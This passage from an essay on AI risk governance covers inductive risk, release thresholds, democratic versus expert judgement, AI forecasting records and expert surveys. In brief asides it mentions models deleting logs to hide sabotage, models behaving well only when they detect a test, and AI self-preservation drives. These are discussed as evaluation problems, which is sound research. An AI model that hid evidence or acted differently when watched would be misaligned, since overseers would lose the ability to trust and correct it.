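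The classic argument for this comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), who pointed out in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk".

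### One estimate and two decisions

Suppose a company's evaluators estimate that releasing a new model carries a 2% probability of serious harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals. Ana and Ben sit on the panel that decides about the release, and both accept the estimate. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *B* the benefit of a release that goes well, and *H* the loss from one that goes badly, each compared with withholding the model. If they weigh each outcome by its probability, they should favour release when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*, which is the same as

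$$p < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

Ana thinks the harm would be 20 times as bad as a safe release would be good. The highest probability of harm she can accept is therefore 1/21, or about 4.8%, so she votes to release the model. Ben thinks the harm would be 100 times as bad. His limit is 1/101, or about 1%, so he votes to withhold it. Their votes differ because they weigh the harm differently, and neither has made a mistake about AI.

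Better evidence could still end their disagreement about whether to release the model. Both would release it if more tests lowered the estimate to 0.5%, and both would withhold it if the estimate rose to 6%. They disagree only when the estimate falls between about 1% and 4.8%. Part of their disagreement about *H* may also be factual, since Ben may know more than Ana about what happens in a hospital without computers. But they could agree on all these facts and still differ about how many early cures would make up for a given number of deaths.

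A 2% risk is safe enough by Ana's standard but much too high by Ben's. If the evaluators had reported only that the model was "safe", they would have chosen between these standards for the panel without saying so.

### Leaving the values to someone else

Evaluators could try to avoid these value judgements by reporting the probability and letting others decide what to do about it. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value, and so has still judged some evidence to be good enough. His reply seems hasty, because an evaluator can report a range, say how confident she is in it, and leave open whether anyone should act on it.

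Douglas (2000) gives a better reason to doubt that the remedy is enough. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, she argues that scientists take inductive risks long before they have a result to report. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Pathologists have examined the study's rat liver slides at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990, seven pathologists who reviewed the slides at the paper industry's request had so much trouble agreeing that they settled the classifications by majority vote.

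A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as harmless may make dioxins look safer than they are and so harm public health, while counting them all as cancer may burden industry with needless rules. Hiding from pathologists which rats had received dioxins would help, but the livers from the two highest-dose groups showed other damage that revealed their exposure. The choice had consequences for regulation, since Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 count.

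People who grade AI tests face similar borderline cases. If a model deletes a log file during a test, a grader has to decide whether the deletion was routine cleanup or an attempt to hide evidence. A panel that receives only the final percentage can't tell how the graders decided. Graders could avoid this by reporting the rate with and without the doubtful cases. If 2 runs in 100 show clear sabotage and 3 more are doubtful, the panel should see both 2% and 5%.

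The size of a test also affects which errors are likely. Douglas notes that a study with 50 rats at each dose can't detect a dose that gives cancer to one extra rat in a hundred. Similarly, if a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, a test of 50 runs will show no misbehaviour about 61% of the time. It takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. AI evaluators can usually repeat runs cheaply, whereas a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. But more runs won't settle the borderline cases, or help if the model behaves well whenever it detects a test.

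Some dispute that social values belong in this work. In *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) argue that a statistical threshold only helps scientists decide whether to accept a piece of evidence, while accepting a theory requires corroboration from several methods. They also warn that weighing social consequences invites wishful thinking and makes agreement harder, because people disagree about values in ways that evidence can't resolve. They think a narrower version of the inductive risk argument poses a serious problem only for policy advice and perhaps for science done in a hurry.

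Testing a model before its release is usually both of those. Their warning about wishful thinking still applies, particularly to evaluators whose employer profits if the model passes. It is a reason for evaluators to publish how they treated doubtful cases, so that people with different values can redo the count.

### A precedent from particle physics

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) criticises how scientists once set a limit for catastrophic risk. In 1999 some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would set off a runaway reaction and consume the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also sought reassurance from the fact that similar collisions happen naturally in space without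 destroying the Moon or the stars. One group calculated that the probability of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or 1 in 50 million, and described this as a safe limit.

Kent multiplied that figure by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and got 120 expected deaths. He doubts that any government would have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, thought it "absurd" to multiply the two numbers. Kent replies that most people consider a disaster that kills *N* people at least *N* times as bad as one that kills one person, and that a rational community does not prefer risking such a disaster to losing the same expected number of lives for certain.

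Kent then asks what limit would be consistent with other policies. British guidelines on nuclear waste rejected any risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Applied to a risk of killing everyone on Earth, the same standard gives a limit of about 10<sup>−15</sup> per year. He also estimates that some 10<sup>17</sup> people could live during the billion years the Earth has left. If their lives count as much as ours, the limit falls to 10<sup>−22</sup> per year.

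| Source of the limit | Probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths among 6 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur Compton on the first atomic bomb test | 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 18,000 |
| Physicists' "safe" limit for the collider | 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> over ten years | 120 |
| Natural risk of extinction from an asteroid | about 10<sup>−9</sup> per year | 6 per year |
| British nuclear waste policy | 10<sup>−15</sup> per year | 0.000006 per year |
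| The same policy, counting future people | 10<sup>−22</sup> per year | 6 × 10<sup>−13</sup> per year |

In 1953, Rudner asked how sure the atomic scientists had needed to be that their bomb would not start an unstoppable chain reaction. The first row gives a partial answer. Compton, a senior physicist on the project, reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million. The physicist Hans Bethe suggested to Kent that Compton had made the number up, and said the number was far too large. People at CERN and Brookhaven discussed using the asteroid figure as a standard, reasoning that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than a natural one. Kent is unpersuaded, since nobody would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year on the grounds that far more die of natural causes.

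A competent risk analyst would have caught two of the physicists' mistakes without any help from the public. The first group said its result made the collider safe to run for 500 million years. But if the risk were as high as the group's limit allowed, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. The second group at first described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but dropped the phrase after Kent objected. Kent proposes that people agree on acceptable risk limits in advance and that the debate include experts with no stake in the experiment.

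The last two rows of the table differ by a factor of ten million, entirely because of a view about future people. Kent holds that view himself but admits that the majority may not.

His limits don't transfer directly to AI. He concedes that they may be too strict because they leave out the benefits of the research, and the benefits of AI could be far larger than those of a collider. The risk from the collider was also probably zero, whereas few people would say that about advanced AI. A limit of 10<sup>−15</sup> would probably forbid every release of a powerful model, since no one could show that a model met it. But his point about timing does apply, because a company that chooses its limit after seeing the test results will be tempted to choose one that its model passes.

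### Democratising the study of existential risk

In *Democratising Risk*, a book chapter that follows their 2021 paper of the same name, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise research on existential risk more broadly. They say a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field, which studies threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. This approach combines the hope that technology will turn humans into something better with the beliefs that we should maximise total wellbeing and that the distant future often matters more than the present. They argue that few people share these values, that more diverse and democratic groups would make better judgements, and that public approval would restrain extreme measures.

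Cremer and Kemp are right that the field's definitions contain value judgements. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. That definition covers a nuclear war that killed everyone, but also a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress. It might also cover a permanent ban on advanced AI. People who hear a probability of "existential catastrophe" are unlikely to know that the term is this broad. Cremer and Kemp say that journalists have repeatedly reported the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century as the chance of human extinction.

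Cremer and Kemp's evidence that few people share these values is weaker. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of respondents were men. Neither survey shows what the general public thinks, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked.

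Cremer announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement whose donors fund much of this research. A commenter on the post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer, 2021), argued that people with quite ordinary values would reach the same priorities. The commenter imagined someone who wants 8 billion unenhanced humans to keep living happily on Earth for 100,000 years, and who gives future generations only 1% of the weight of the present one. The commenter said this person would make the same decisions as a techno-utopian for many practical purposes.

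This reply defends what the field studies, but does much less to defend any limit it recommends. If people live for 80 years, 10 trillion would be born in that time, and weighted at 1% they would count as much as 100 billion people alive today. Extinction would then be about 13 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now living alone. On Kent's figures it would be about ten million times as bad. Either number gives good reason to study how AI could cause extinction, but people who accept different numbers will set limits on the risk of extinction for the same benefit that differ by a factor of more than 700,000.

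### Would a more diverse group judge better?

Cremer and Kemp claim that diverse groups would judge better, relying on Landemore and on Hong and Page's theorem that a random group of problem solvers can outperform the best ones. The theorem fits their argument poorly because its agents agree on the value of every solution, while Cremer and Kemp's main complaint is that people disagree about which futures are valuable. If Ana and Ben were searching for the best release policy, Ana could pass Ben a policy that she considered an improvement and he considered a disaster.

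The theorem might still apply to the factual part of the work, such as identifying how AI could cause a catastrophe. But the agents in the theorem can also tell at once whether a new solution is better, and no one can check a theory of human extinction that way.

People who share an assumption are unlikely to notice it, so a field whose members all regard technological progress as essential may build that belief into its definitions without meaning to. One colleague who disagrees may be enough to point it out. Disagreement is also less likely to surface when researchers depend on the same few donors. Cremer reported that some senior researchers had tried to prevent the paper's publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Several funders answered on the forum that they welcomed such criticism, and one offered to pay for more of it. If researchers do keep quiet, their published estimates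 will look more independent than they are.

This is an argument for recruiting researchers with other outlooks and funding them from other sources, but it doesn't show that ordinary citizens should take part. The commenter who imagined the 8 billion unenhanced humans was also unsure what "democratise" meant in practice, and assumed that Cremer and Kemp did not want randomly chosen citizens to do the research. Their proposal is fairly specific about this. They want a wider range of scholars to do the research, and they want policy recommendations to go through deliberative assemblies and then to ordinary citizens for approval.

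### Public approval as a brake

Cremer and Kemp see that approval as a fail-safe. They think ordinary people would never agree to sacrifice a billion lives for a tiny improvement in humanity's chances of reaching a distant utopia, although some ways of calculating expected value could support it. They add that voters are unlikely to tolerate a risk that might kill them, and that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war.

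Their main example of an extreme measure is Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance to stop individuals from using some future technology to destroy civilisation. Commenters on the forum objected, fairly, that Bostrom had recommended this only if such technologies exist, that he leaves open whether they do, and that he had described the dangers of surveillance himself. Cremer answered that Bostrom had published in a policy journal, with a box listing the policy implications, and that what matters is how readers in power interpret the article. If she is right about those readers, a requirement of public approval could be useful even though Bostrom's position is more careful than the paper suggests.

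Requiring extreme measures to wait for public approval makes everyone safer if the measure is releasing a dangerous model, but could be disastrous if it is an emergency shutdown of a model that is already causing harm. Cremer and Kemp mention complaints that the public is far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. They take this as a sign that the public doesn't neglect catastrophic risks, but if the complaints are justified, the caution has downsides too.

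Elected representatives have not always restrained extreme measures either. One of Cremer and Kemp's examples of a dangerous overreaction is the Patriot Act, which the US Congress passed within 45 days of the September 2001 attacks. Cremer and Kemp could reply, correctly, that Congress is not a deliberative assembly of ordinary citizens. But then the good record of elected governments on famine and war is not evidence for such assemblies.

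### Moral experts and the values of AI systems

Someone also has to choose the values that an AI system acts on. It might make sense to leave that choice to specialists in ethics if they could identify the right values, but nobody can check a moral philosopher's record the way one can check a weather forecaster's.

Experts have ways of coping with this uncertainty. Steingrüber and Baum discuss a rule under which experts assign each moral theory a probability and choose the action that does best on average across the theories. Suppose they give an 80% probability to a theory on which releasing a model is worth 1 unit, and 20% to one on which it is worth −10. The average is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so under this rule they should withhold the model even though they think releasing it is probably right.

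This requires experts to choose the probabilities and to measure different theories on a single scale, which may not be possible. Cremer and Kemp add that such methods tend to let total utilitarianism outweigh every other theory if future populations are assumed to be large. Even if experts gave only a 5% probability to a theory that counts Kent's 10<sup>17</sup> future people in full, those people would still count for 600,000 times as much as everyone alive today. A rule meant to respect moral disagreement could therefore let one theory determine the decision.

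Steingrüber and Baum also find problems with leaving the choice to the public. Any democratic procedure rests on its own values, such as equal votes, which some of the people affected may reject. And if the procedure is limited to principles that everybody accepts, there may be so few that they hardly constrain the system. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither experts nor the public may be enough alone. They suggest that a hybrid of the two may suit at least some uses of AI, but leave open how to divide the work.

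One of their suggestions is to split it into identifying the relevant reasons, judging how strong each one is, and combining them into a rule. Take the question of whether a chatbot should alert a parent when a teenager mentions suicide. Teenagers might say they would stop confiding in it, and parents might say they would want to know. A specialist in ethics or child protection might add a reason both groups had missed, such as the danger of alerting an abusive parent. The public could then judge how much each reason should count. This division seems sensible because a specialist can point out a reason people had overlooked but has no obvious authority to tell them how much to care about it.

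Steingrüber and Baum also point out that people need not agree on an AI system's values if they can choose among several systems. An assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce anyone who can easily use another one or go to the shop. Steingrüber and Baum therefore want safeguards against monopolies. But being able to choose doesn't help with the release decision that Ana and Ben face. If a model makes it easier to attack hospitals, patients are at risk whether or not they use it. The case for consulting the public is therefore stronger for limits on catastrophic risk than for an assistant's everyday behaviour, at least where people can switch assistants.

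### Whose tolerance for risk?

In polls, far more American adults say AI is developing too fast than too slowly, and many worry that it could threaten humanity.

These answers suggest that a company eager to release its models quickly is more tolerant of risk than much of the public. They don't show what limit the public would set. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may want a month's delay or a permanent ban, and may be thinking about jobs rather than disasters. Asking people directly for a maximum probability would also be difficult, because their answers could depend on the wording. Kent notes that a 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> risk of death is about the same as an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack, which worries hardly anyone. The same probability of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths, which sounds intolerable. A useful survey would have to give people both descriptions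 and time to think about them.

People outside the United States are also at risk. People in much of Asia tend to be more enthusiastic about AI than people in Europe and North America. A strict American limit might delay benefits that people elsewhere want, and a loose one might expose them to harms they never accepted.

Counting harm to foreigners can reverse a decision even if nobody's values change. Suppose Ana considered only her own country when she judged that the harm would be 20 times as bad as the benefit. If the attack would do equal damage in four other countries that gain nothing from the release, the harm becomes 100 times as bad as the benefit. Her limit then falls from 4.8% to about 1%, the same as Ben's, and she should vote to withhold the model. A national assembly could overlook foreigners as easily as a national panel of experts could. Cremer and Kemp suggest assemblies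 of citizens from around the world, which would at least include people from those four countries.

No assembly can include future people. A commenter on the forum criticised Cremer and Kemp for not mentioning this, and the criticism is fair, since their subject is the long-term future. Appointing someone to speak for future people doesn't avoid the problem, because the spokesperson would have to decide how much future people count. Experts in existential risk have thought about this more than most people, but their values are the ones in dispute.

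Kent's calculation combines two questions that it may help to separate. The first is whether we should protect people who will live after us as carefully as we protect each other. The British guidelines on nuclear waste say we should, and many people would probably agree. The second is whether it is an additional loss if future people never exist. This is much more controversial, and Kent's strictest limit depends on the answer. A panel that sets a risk limit for AI could state which answer to the second question it assumed, and publish the limit it would have chosen under the other answer.

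## How well experts and the public have predicted AI

People who want experts alone to govern AI usually assume that experts know best where the technology is heading. We can test part of that assumption, because experts, company leaders and members of the public have all made predictions for specific dates, some of which have passed.

### Forecasts that have come due

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

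Many of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel survey of over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Todd also scored a survey of AI researchers and his own forecasts, which were bolder than most.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
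| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Just over 3 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
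| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024) | September 2026 |

The length of a software task here means the time a human expert would need for it.

This record is evidence against relying on the public to judge how much time there is to act, and against relying heavily on outside experts. The AI researchers' median date for the mathematics problem was 28 years too late, even though they made the forecast less than two years before AI solved a problem of that kind. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, and their skill apparently did not carry over to AI.

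The leaders of the companies that build AI are the best placed to predict when it will advance. They see new models before anyone else and decide how much to spend on the next ones, so their predictions partly reflect their own plans. This makes them useful to consult, but accuracy about timing doesn't settle who should govern AI, and these leaders also profit from the models that a government would be supervising.

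However, accurate forecasts during one period of fast progress could reflect either skill or optimism. Someone who always predicted rapid progress would have scored well over these 18 months and badly in a slow period. The misses are also related. If better models raise scores in mathematics and programming and bring in more revenue, one mistake about how fast models improve will make several forecasts wrong.

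Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. On many tests, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be only a few steps from a high one.

Some forecasts did much better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasters missed mainly on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they underestimated the result by 20 percentage points. Todd points out that most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Predicting those effects is a different skill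 from predicting test scores, and it matters more for many policies.

AI researchers also had a good record before. In a 2016 survey, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later judged that, on the broadest summary, they had got it "just right". But anyone who trusted researchers in December 2024 because of that success would have been badly wrong about mathematics.

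### Forecasts that are still open

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

All three dates already look too late. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Even if that figure doubled only once a year, it would pass eight hours in autumn 2027. The groups' median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours, so Mythos had almost passed them with more than seven months left.

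The groups also differed in how much they had changed their minds. Nine months earlier, the institute had asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Superforecasters had since raised their average answer by 0.39, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. Nobody can score these answers until 2040, but the public seems to have taken the least notice of an unusually eventful year.

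The panel also predicted when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The institute defined AGI as AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2039 at 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%.

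Strictly speaking, these are predictions about what the panel will say, and such questions are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report *Introducing LEAP* after a critic found an error in how it framed another question about panellists' future judgements.

The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, expects much faster progress than the panel does. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The median expert on the panel gave only a 20% chance of AI meeting a lower bar by a date more than a decade later. The panel answered six months before METR published the estimate that most influenced the AI Futures Project, but new evidence can hardly explain such a large difference by itself.

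The group has one of the best records in Todd's comparison. He says that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, its scenario of very rapid progress. But its forecasts have been unstable:

- In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said their forecasts had not changed much. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers before 2029.
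- In November all the forecasters in the group thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

The biggest reason for the November change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The group calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the probability of this was less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

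The model may not have been badly wrong, since unlikely things do happen and METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But a government that had relied on these forecasters alone would have received very different advice in November than in August. If the forecasters are right now, the urgency argument's premise about time is stronger than most experts thought in the spring, and a year-long public consultation could easily finish too late.

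### Inside and outside an AI company

In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 American adults, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but very different expectations of what it would be able to do in the future. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

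Todd's results suggest that Anthropic's staff are more likely to be right, since people who expected less of AI have recently been wrong more often. The staff may also know more, because they can see what is coming and get more out of AI. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. But the staff may also be biased, because people who expect little of AI are unlikely to join an AI company, and employees may gain financially if it succeeds.

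The study also offers epistemic democrats some encouragement. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the connection was about equally strong. Staff and the public seem to disagree about how capable AI will become, rather than about what would follow from a given level of capability. If so, the public mainly lacks information, which advisers can supply. But the choice of advisers matters, since most of the experts in Todd's comparison would have told the public to expect too little of AI.

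The public's slow forecasts have not made it complacent, as the polls on the speed of AI development show.

### Estimates of catastrophe

Forecasts of test scores provide little evidence about who is better at judging danger. Researchers studying judgments of danger have mostly had to compare experts with each other, because the dangerous events are rare or have never happened.

The largest early attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. According to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 169 people took part over four months, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, mostly in particular risks. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the process. Participants first made forecasts alone, then superforecasters and experts discussed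 them in separate groups. The organisers next merged groups of superforecasters with groups of experts, who argued and forecast again. Finally, everyone saw the other groups' forecasts and arguments and could revise their own one last time. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030, and for predicting other participants' forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

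The tournament was designed to let participants persuade each other, but large differences remained. Clancy reports the final median estimates of the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. Specialists put it at 1.22% by 2030 and 10.25% by 2100, while superforecasters put it at 0.25% and 4%. The gap was much wider for the worst outcomes. Clancy calculates that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly risk of death from such dangers 20 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts do, and a yearly risk of human extinction 140 times as high.

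Waiting to see who was right will hardly help. Suppose we consider the two groups equally likely to be right, and 2030 passes without such a pandemic. The probability that the superforecasters were right then rises from 50% to

$$\frac{0.9975}{0.9975+0.9878} \approx 50.2\%$$

Both groups expected the disaster not to happen, so its absence is almost no evidence for either group. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Their record is a good reason to prefer them on questions like those they have answered before, but Todd's comparison shows how they can fail on a technology that changes quickly.

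The forecasts in a newer study are easier to score. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

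On average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe if governments and companies took no additional measures. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical, cost-effective measures, that figure fell to 12%, and no risk fell below 5%.

Later events can test the panel's estimates. With 18 catastrophic risks each given a probability of at least 10%, the expected number that occur by late 2030 is at least 1.8. This holds even if the risks are connected, although the most likely outcomes might then be that none or many occur. If none occurred, that would be some evidence that the panel had been too pessimistic, and much better evidence than a decade without catastrophe would provide about the tournament's forecasts. The test would still be imperfect, because governments will probably take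 some measures and people may dispute what counts as catastrophic damage to democracy.

The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts diverged most about the probability of the worst outcomes. An average of 21.5% could come from a panel where everyone said about 21.5%, or from one where four-fifths said 5% and the rest said 87.5%. A government might react differently to those two panels.

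### Why AI experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience of machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Respondents' opinions tended to form two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought future systems would have no goals of their own, people could always turn them off, and others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Still, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

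Many of these experts knew little about research on AI safety. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew such concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

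Field suggests that scepticism about catastrophic AI risks may come more from not knowing AI safety research than from disagreeing with it, but the evidence is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate these risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. When Field had participants read a short passage, which in most cases argued for taking the dangers seriously, their opinions hardly changed. People may learn little from one passage, but one might expect a bigger effect if ignorance were the main cause.

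Still, the survey shows that expertise in AI is narrower than outsiders may think. Someone can be excellent at training models and have no particular knowledge of how those models might escape control. The reverse was true to a lesser degree, since the most worried participants knew slightly less about machine learning.

### Who answers expert surveys

Expert opinion on AI depends heavily on which experts someone asks. In September 2025, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told Robert Wiblin about surveys in which AI experts were far more optimistic than the American public. That same month, Saeri and colleagues began questioning a panel of AI risk specialists, who gave many risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The specialists rated only the risks they knew about, which ensured some knowledge of the subject, but people often specialise in a danger because they already think it serious.

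Field's results differ sharply by employment. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded Field's work. They may have influenced each other, or the fellowship may have selected people with similar views.

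Such correlations between employer and opinion don't show that the employer caused the opinion, because people also choose jobs that fit what they already believe. Pay may still have an influence, since an engineer's salary may depend on releasing models, and a safety researcher's on donors who fear them. On many questions about AI's progress, employment seems to matter less. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, and professionals in industry and policy. The groups were large enough for big differences to show. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), for example, had answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers. The exception was the leaders of AI companies, who were far more optimistic than the panel's experts.

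Self-selection can distort a survey even if nobody's job affects their opinion. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% responded. Suppose that 20% of all AI experts are very worried, and that a fifth of them respond because the subject matters to them. If only 7.5% of the other experts respond, the overall response rate is 10%, but 40% of respondents are very worried. A survey could also understate worry if worried people are tired of surveys or sceptics are eager to object.

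The Delphi study had a 20% response rate among the 826 people whose responses the researchers could track. Others joined through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that self-nominated experts may be unusually concerned about AI, and that their experts had no proven record as forecasters. They also note that 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. A larger survey that recruited people in the same way would have narrower margins of error but the same biases.

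### What disagreement among experts implies

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying forecasts after noticing in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. This raised the question of what "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Disagreement about AI raises the same question, because if one group of experts thinks a disaster is 140 times as likely as another group does, at least one group is badly wrong, whatever its members' credentials.

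This disagreement weakens any single group's claim to decide for everyone else. If decisions are left to experts, someone has to choose the experts, and that choice may largely settle the outcome. A government that wanted to release a model could appoint people from Field's tool cluster, while one that wanted to stop the release could appoint people from his agent cluster. Both could truthfully say they had followed expert advice. The disagreement also makes it harder for laypeople to tell which experts deserve trust.

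Expert disagreement about the danger of AI doesn't show that the public's estimates are any better. If one expert puts the risk at 1% and another at 20%, that is no reason to think a guess of 90% is just as good. On the pace of AI progress, where we can check the forecasts, the public did worse than AI experts, who themselves expected slower progress than occurred. The public could still be right about the danger, but it would need better evidence than expert disagreement.

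Disagreement is better evidence for consulting several kinds of experts. Averaging their estimates keeps a government from relying on the worst group by chance, but it does not remove a bias that all the experts share, as the forecasts of 2025 and 2026 showed.

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study disagreed about who is exposed to each risk, which better evidence could settle. They also disagreed about who is responsible for preventing it, which depends largely on how one thinks liability should be shared among the companies that build, host and use AI. More data would not resolve this second disagreement, and technical skill gives the experts no special authority over it.

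Some factual disagreements don't affect the decision. Suppose the panel considering a model's release hears that superforecasters put the risk of serious harm at 0.25% and specialists put it at 1.22%. Ana, who accepts risks up to 4.8%, would release the model whichever estimate is right. Ben's limit is about 1%, so he would release it only if he believed the superforecasters. The panel therefore needs to know its members' limits before it spends months trying to resolve the disagreement.

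## What happens when citizens deliberate about AI

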